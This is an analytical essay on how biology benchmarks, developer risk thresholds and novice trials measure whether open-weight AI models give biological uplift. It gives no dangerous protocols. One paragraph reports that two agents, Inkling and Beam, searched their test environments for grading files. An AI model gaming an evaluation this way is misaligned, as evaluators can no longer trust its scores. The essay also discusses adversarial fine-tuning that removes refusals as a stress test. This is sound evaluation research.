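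None of these estimates is specific to biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered sensitive questions, not whether its answers were correct. In describing its refusal test, BioTIER, SecureBio says closed models are around four months ahead of open ones.

In the table, none of the open models in Reflection AI's November report had reached GPT-5.5's April scores on either the HPCT or the WCB. This suggests a lag of more than six months, though the HPCT difference is within the margin of error. On the MBCT, two open models had already passed GPT-5.5.

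How testers count refusals can shift the lag by months. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56.2% on WCB with refusals excluded, compared with 47.9% for Kimi K3. But GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions. If those count as wrong, as Reflection AI counted them for the open models, its score falls to about 47%, close to Kimi K3's. The comparison is approximate because different graders marked the two models.

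All these lags are for open models as released, and adversarial fine-tuning could shorten them. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b with adversarial fine-tuning and a browser roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, less than four months after OpenAI released o3.

### Today's open models and the fine-tuned gpt-oss

Even without adversarial fine-tuning, current open models very probably outscore the fine-tuned gpt-oss on SecureBio's question sets. Wallace and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's average only in relation to other models, so the comparison has to go through o3. According to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists on the text-only VCT, or roughly 44%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only part of VCT-v2. The two versions have different questions, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same on both full versions, which suggests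 that they are about equally hard for a strong model.

The best open models now score 12 to 13 points higher on the HPCT and the MBCT than the released gpt-oss-120b did in Meta's evaluation. To match them, gpt-oss would have needed to gain that much on both tests from fine-tuning and a browser, which would be hard to reconcile with its small lead over DeepSeek R1-0528. The newer models also reached their scores without a browser or any other tool.

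Epoch AI's index of general ability gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On it, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap substantially, and the index doesn't measure biology separately.

The main gap in the evidence concerns models' ability to find faults in laboratory protocols. This was the fine-tuned gpt-oss's weakest skill, and Reflection AI's biology tests include neither ProtocolQA nor TroubleshootingBench. A newer open model would probably do better on TroubleshootingBench, since GPT-6 Astra passed the expert threshold there. ProtocolQA might not show an improvement even if there were one, since GPT-6 Astra also scored below the experts' median on it.

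If the answer is yes, fine-tuning let OpenAI see what ordinary open models would be able to do about ten months later, when GLM-5.2 was released. A new open model that matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss would then add little to what people can already download. The fair comparison for a fine-tuned model released now is with its current rivals after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune three rivals in 2025, and Reflection AI's report includes 12.

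### Harder questions, unpublished results and agent tasks

Testers have responded partly by revising their question sets. A harder set gives scores room to rise again, but a revised set is not always harder, as GPT-6.2 Astra's equal scores on the VCT and VCT-v2 show. New questions also cannot separate models that are equally good.

Testers can take answers from unpublished experimental results instead of from experts, as OpenAI's Bio-Probe does with 21 such results. Other new tests measure a model's work against an outside standard. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, which Turner describes, asks a model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It tests each method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades the method's originality separately. SecureBio's ReproBAIT has an agent rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers. A version of GPT-6.2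 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across ReproBAIT's tasks. Scores can exceed 100% because an agent can outperform the published baseline, so the test has no fixed maximum.

*ABC-Bench* is the best-documented biology benchmark for agents, which can run programs, read the results and try again. In its robot task, for example, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure in simulation, and a separate program checks the volumes, equipment and steps. This avoids the artificial format of short-answer questions, but the expert baseline is hard to interpret.

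Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the DNA-design task, 12 experts averaged 0.33 out of 1. That average, its standard error and the models' percentiles are consistent with seven experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one scoring 1. If that is right, the median expert scored zero, and any partial success would have beaten it. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and ranked at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and ranked at the 92nd, ahead of four more experts.

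The experts' trouble may have been with programming more than biology. Liu and colleagues required the experts to have two years of Python experience but still found errors in their code. They note that an expert would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. So the result is good evidence that models can write the necessary programs, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than the experts.

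Open models saturated the DNA-design task within months. Liu and colleagues published their results in June 2026, and by November three open models succeeded on every attempt, under a stricter rule that gave no partial credit. A harder design task from the same benchmark still separated the models. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% on it and Beam 27.9%, although the two were level on the HPCT. The harder task is therefore useful, but it has only ten problems, and language models grade the answers.

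Agents can also search the environment in which a test runs. Reflection AI found that Inkling and Beam searched their test environments for files about the grading but found nothing that helped. Designers of agent tasks therefore have to guard against a source of inflated scores that multiple-choice tests don't have.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests agents on 25 tasks from biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. With data and tools, the closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and the open models 70%. GLM 5.3, the best open model, passed 81.3%, against 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open models still have room to improve, but the leading closed models are near the maximum. Access to data and tools raised pass rates by 32 to 55 points, and with that access the best and worst models were 39 points apart. A fine-tuned model's score could therefore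 depend as much on the tools its testers supplied as on the model.

The models rank differently on different agent benchmarks. On a biology benchmark, Vals AI counted 74 failed attempts, including refusals, for Kimi K3, 56 for GPT-6 Astra and 102 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An agent benchmark can also lack a threshold at which scores become concerning. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for this simulation.

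Testers have hardly used these newer methods on adversarially fine-tuned open models. SecureBio gave the fine-tuned gpt-oss some agent tasks in 2025, and Liu and colleagues list the gpt-oss model card among the documents that refer to tasks from *ABC-Bench*. But Liu and colleagues report results only for models without adversarial fine-tuning, as does Reflection AI. CAISI did not remove the refusal training from any model it tested.

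In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran refusal-suppressed versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small on its own dual-use tests, some of which checked whether a model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. It found no new uplift and described the results as comparable to those of existing open models. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the Inkling models and the existing ones were equally capable or the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

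## Comparing scores with frontier-model risk thresholds

Developers test models for biological risk partly to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies. These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help. A benchmark score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so developers have to argue for what a score implies about a threshold. The best-documented example is OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss.

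### The wording of the High threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High threshold. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches this threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and the baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

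A benchmark score measures a model's answers, but not how much the model helps a novice. Similarly, a telephone adviser might answer 60% of questions about failed yoghurt correctly, but that figure doesn't show how many callers would have made good yoghurt anyway, how many can describe what went wrong, or how many follow the advice properly. OpenAI also gives no number for how much help counts as "meaningful", so even if the help were measured perfectly, people could still disagree about whether a model meets the threshold.

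The threshold's baseline is 2021, so it compares a new model with a world that had no chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. A model could therefore be rated High even if it added nothing to what people can already download.

### The argument for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI published its Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was below High, but not the group's detailed reasoning. Wallace and colleagues say their paper does not make the final determination. Their results do suggest an argument, though:

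1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored at or below o3 in biology.
2. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.
3. A model that scores no higher than a model below High is also below High.
4. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b is therefore below High.

The claim about scores is roughly right, except for the one-point lead over o3 on the Gryphon multiple-choice questions. On SecureBio's tests, however, the claim rests on an average, which can hide an important strength. Suppose a project has four stages, and model A's advice gives a novice a 60% chance of completing each one. Model B's advice gives a 90% chance for each of the first two stages and a 30% chance for each of the last two, so its average is also 60%. A novice would finish the project 13% of the time using only A, 7% using only B, and 29% using B for the first two stages and A for the rest.

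A model with uneven scores can thus be less useful than its average suggests to someone who has no other model, and more useful to someone who has a second one. gpt-oss was good at long written answers but poor at finding faults in protocols. Its one-point lead over o3 was too small to matter much to someone combining models. Still, a developer who relies on an average should check that no single result is far above the comparison model's.

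The judgement on o3 is a less reliable basis. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk classification soon. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, as High when it launched on 17 July, and released gpt-oss 19 days later.

OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent is consistent with its earlier judgment of o3, because the newer product could do more. But it suggests that the threshold lay somewhere between the two, and that o3 may have been only a little below it. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the closed comparison model for the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Adding ChatGPT agent would have shown how far gpt-oss was from a model above the threshold. If ChatGPT agent had scored only a few points higher than gpt-oss, a modest improvement in an attacker's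 fine-tuning might have been enough for gpt-oss to match it.

Inferring equal danger from equal scores assumes that the tests cover everything relevant. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models might also differ in how often they make things up, and novices are the users least likely to notice such errors. gpt-oss may therefore be less useful to a novice than its biology scores suggest. In a test of facts about people, without a browser, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

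Wrongly judging a model to be below the High threshold is more serious when its weights are open, because OpenAI cannot recall the model. The threshold is defined by capability, so open release doesn't affect whether a model reaches it. Open release is a reason to require a larger margin below the threshold, but OpenAI did not say what margin it required.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk is separate from whether the model reached the High threshold, because a model could be High and still barely ahead of other open models. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability, and that their estimate is noisy. OpenAI is firmer in the model card, where it answers "no" when asking whether the release would significantly advance open models. The two statements are compatible only because "significantly" is not defined.

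### METR's review

METR published its account of the fine-tuning review in October 2025. It had made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own table counts eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The difference may be a recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed, one of six it had marked as urgent. OpenAI adopted the other five. It ran more checks on ProtocolQA, which led to the corrected scores, and used training data closer to that test. It also plotted performance over repeated attempts, described the assumed attacker more clearly, and reported separate figures for refusals.

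The unresolved recommendation was for OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed, and to explain them. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

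Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to reach a preferred conclusion. OpenAI's two replies could both be accurate, because a fixed score might trigger a review that then weighs all the evidence. There is good reason to allow for judgement, since a faulty test could otherwise decide a rating by itself, and an early version of ProtocolQA did overestimate the models. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing its models. If its staff can override the thresholds once they know the scores, the thresholds restrain them very little, and outsiders cannot check whether they have done so.

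OpenAI's verdict on o3 hints at its criteria, since ProtocolQA was the only one of the original four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The gpt-oss model card calls ProtocolQA a required component of the assessment, so perhaps OpenAI would rate a model High only if it did well at finding errors in protocols. If so, the verdict on gpt-oss depended mainly on the protocol tests, and the model's good scores on other tests could not have changed that verdict.

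METR proposes that developers publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between releases, but recognises that this is difficult when new tests come into use. As a compromise, developers could update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper from its discussion of the thresholds. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method, but METR did not endorse the verdict.

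### Current thresholds

The other developers' thresholds are no easier to convert into scores. The table summarises the main biology and chemistry thresholds in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Threshold | Who would get help | What they could do with it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | The tools of 2021 |
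| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop new weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Meta, first chemical and biological outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Acquire known weapons of medium impact | What is possible without general-purpose AI |

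Given these differences, a model could reach one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI's definition covers creating a known threat, for example, while Anthropic's also requires the potential for catastrophic damage. A developer who calls a model "below the threshold" has to name the threshold and its version. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026, and the current policy took effect in July.

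Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong overall case for safety, and acknowledges that they may disagree about what a good case looks like.

Meta lists example capabilities that would enable each outcome. For the outcome in the table, these include graduate-level knowledge, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts. The biology tests in Meta's report on Code World Model cover the first two fairly well. None measures how well a model explains technical information to non-experts, although the people in this scenario would depend on those explanations.

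### Meta's comparison with other open models

Meta compared Code World Model with three similar open-weight models. Because Code World Model did no better than the others in biology, Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. It rated the model "moderate", the lowest of the three levels in its framework at the time.

With this method, Meta doesn't need to know what score would be dangerous, and a flaw in a test is likely to affect all the models. Withholding a model also achieves little if people can already download a more capable one. For Code World Model, the method supports a fairly clear conclusion about marginal risk, but it cannot show that the model is safe in absolute terms, because the comparison models might give novices meaningful help.

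The method becomes less reliable when each new model is slightly better than the last. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test, real danger begins at 60%, and developers accept any release that scores no more than three points above its rivals. After seven releases, each three points better than the one before, the best open model scores 61%, which is above the danger threshold even though every release met the developers' rule.

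Measurement error can have the same effect even if no one chooses a tolerance. Meta's scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test have margins of error of eight or nine points either way, so a model that is actually five points better than its rivals would usually look comparable to them. Four such releases in a row would add 20 points.

Developers have already begun to use one another's releases as points of comparison. OpenAI cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when it argued that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Meta then compared its own model with gpt-oss-120b, and Reflection AI did the same when it assessed Beam. By the time of Reflection's assessment, the best open-model score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test was about 13 points higher than in Meta's report. A developer could show this increase by including one fixed model, such as the original gpt-oss-120b, in every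 comparison and reporting the total change since that model's release.

Meta's newer framework adds an absolute assessment. Meta still evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models, but it must also decide whether the new model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome. It decides this before applying safeguards and aims to draw out the model's full abilities. Its report on Muse Spark compares the model with both Meta's risk thresholds and comparable models.

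Small updates to a single model can also accumulate. The framework presumes that minor fine-tuning doesn't change a model's risk level. But one trigger for a new report is a substantial increase in computing resources over the last version that had a report. Because Meta measures the increase from that version, not the latest update, a series of small updates should eventually trigger a new assessment. No equivalent rule covers a series of open models from different companies.

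Meta says the framework applies to both open and closed releases. This has become more important since August 2026. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer that month and promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

### A laboratory trial with novices

All these thresholds concern help to people, so the most direct evidence comes from giving people a model and measuring what they achieve. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what benchmarks, trials with people and developers' frameworks cover, and how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Two studies from February 2026 show how much the results can depend on whether novices work in a laboratory or at a computer.

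*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory study, which involved 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

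Five tasks together modelled a virology workflow without using a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
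| Completed it, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. They may have helped with cell culture, where the difference was statistically significant among people who attended regularly but narrowly missed significance in the full groups. The group with models also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

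The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. So few participants finished them that two more successes would have put the model group ahead. At those rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

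This trial is also relevant to the argument for releasing gpt-oss because o3 was one of the models participants could use. The comparison group had no language models, so its tools were close to the 2021 tools in OpenAI's definition. The modest results somewhat support OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, although OpenAI did not have them when it released gpt-oss. They cannot confirm it because the trial could have missed a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

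The results also suggest that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the focus of OpenAI's tests for High, may not be the only or main bottlenecks for novices. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. A task that required planning with DNA sequences was much harder, and the models often gave wrong answers about it.

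People also got less out of the models than one would expect from a benchmark. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what went wrong. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

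### A study at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect. Its 57 participants worked on questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the web. The other 47 had science backgrounds, could program, and mostly did one longer task each.

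On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the web alone and 41.3% with models, compared with 31.0% for experts. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models still scored lower than experts, 25.3% compared with 32.5%.

The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the scores. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The effect is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes a small one.

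However, much of this gain is the model's own ability, since a novice can pass on a model's answer to a written question without understanding it. On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices closed a little under 60% of the gap between their web-only score and the 43.8% that o3 scored alone. The study therefore confirms that people can get good answers from these models, but it is weaker evidence that they could use those answers in a laboratory.

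There were two exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%, though some participants had found questions from the test online, which may have contributed to the difference. On a long virology design task, models gave no measurable benefit. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and finding the right source may have been a large part of the help models could otherwise have given.

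This study has other limits. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, so one unusually able participant could affect the averages. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. Participants also knew when they had access to a model, and may have tried harder when they did.

Together, the two studies suggest that test scores overstate how much models help novices in practice, at least for the models of mid-2025. The studies differed in participants, tasks and scoring as well as setting, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to laboratory work. Novices may also get more help from newer models, especially if they learn to use them better.

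### Ruling risk out and proving it

A score that overstates practical help can still be useful for ruling risk out. A low score suggests that the model lacks something a novice needs, while a high score rules out only one possible obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 models would give novices meaningful help, and that a troubleshooting test gives a high score to 19 of these 20 and to 40 of the 80 harmless models. Only 1 of the 41 low-scoring models would then give meaningful help, compared with 19 of the 59 high-scoring models.

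- Of the 41 models with low scores, one is dangerous, or about 2%.
- Of the 59 models with high scores, 19 are dangerous, or about 32%.

A low score cuts the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. A high score raises it only to 32%, because many harmless models also score high.

The low score is this reassuring only if the testers have measured the model's full ability. If they use poor prompts or leave refusals in place, so that only 12 of the 20 dangerous models score highly, then eight of the 48 models with low scores are dangerous, or about 17%. A low score then gives almost no reassurance. Adversarial fine-tuning is valuable because it makes testers less likely to mistake a dangerous open model for a harmless one.

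This reasoning also supports OpenAI's verdict better than the comparison with o3 does. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the expert marks on either protocol test, even with a browser and extra training. If novices need expert-level help with failed experiments, those results count against High however well the model did on other tests, so there is no need to average the scores. But the argument fails if advice below the expert level is enough, or if the novice can get the missing help from another model. It also depends on the tests being sound, and GPT-6 Astra's low score on ProtocolQA is a reason to doubt that they are.

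Once a model scores well on every test, its developer can no longer rule out risk in this way. OpenAI faced this problem in cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical, the level above High. The developer of a closed model can then treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards. For an open-weight model, those safeguards would have to keep working after other people retrain the model. Otherwise, the developer has to withhold the weights or find other evidence that the model gives novices little help.

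A trial with novices could provide such evidence, but it is hard to fit into a release schedule. The laboratory study took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, and its results came out six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the study was still under way. Neither study reports giving participants an adversarially fine-tuned open-weight model, so how much practical help such a model would give a novice still has to be inferred from its test scores.
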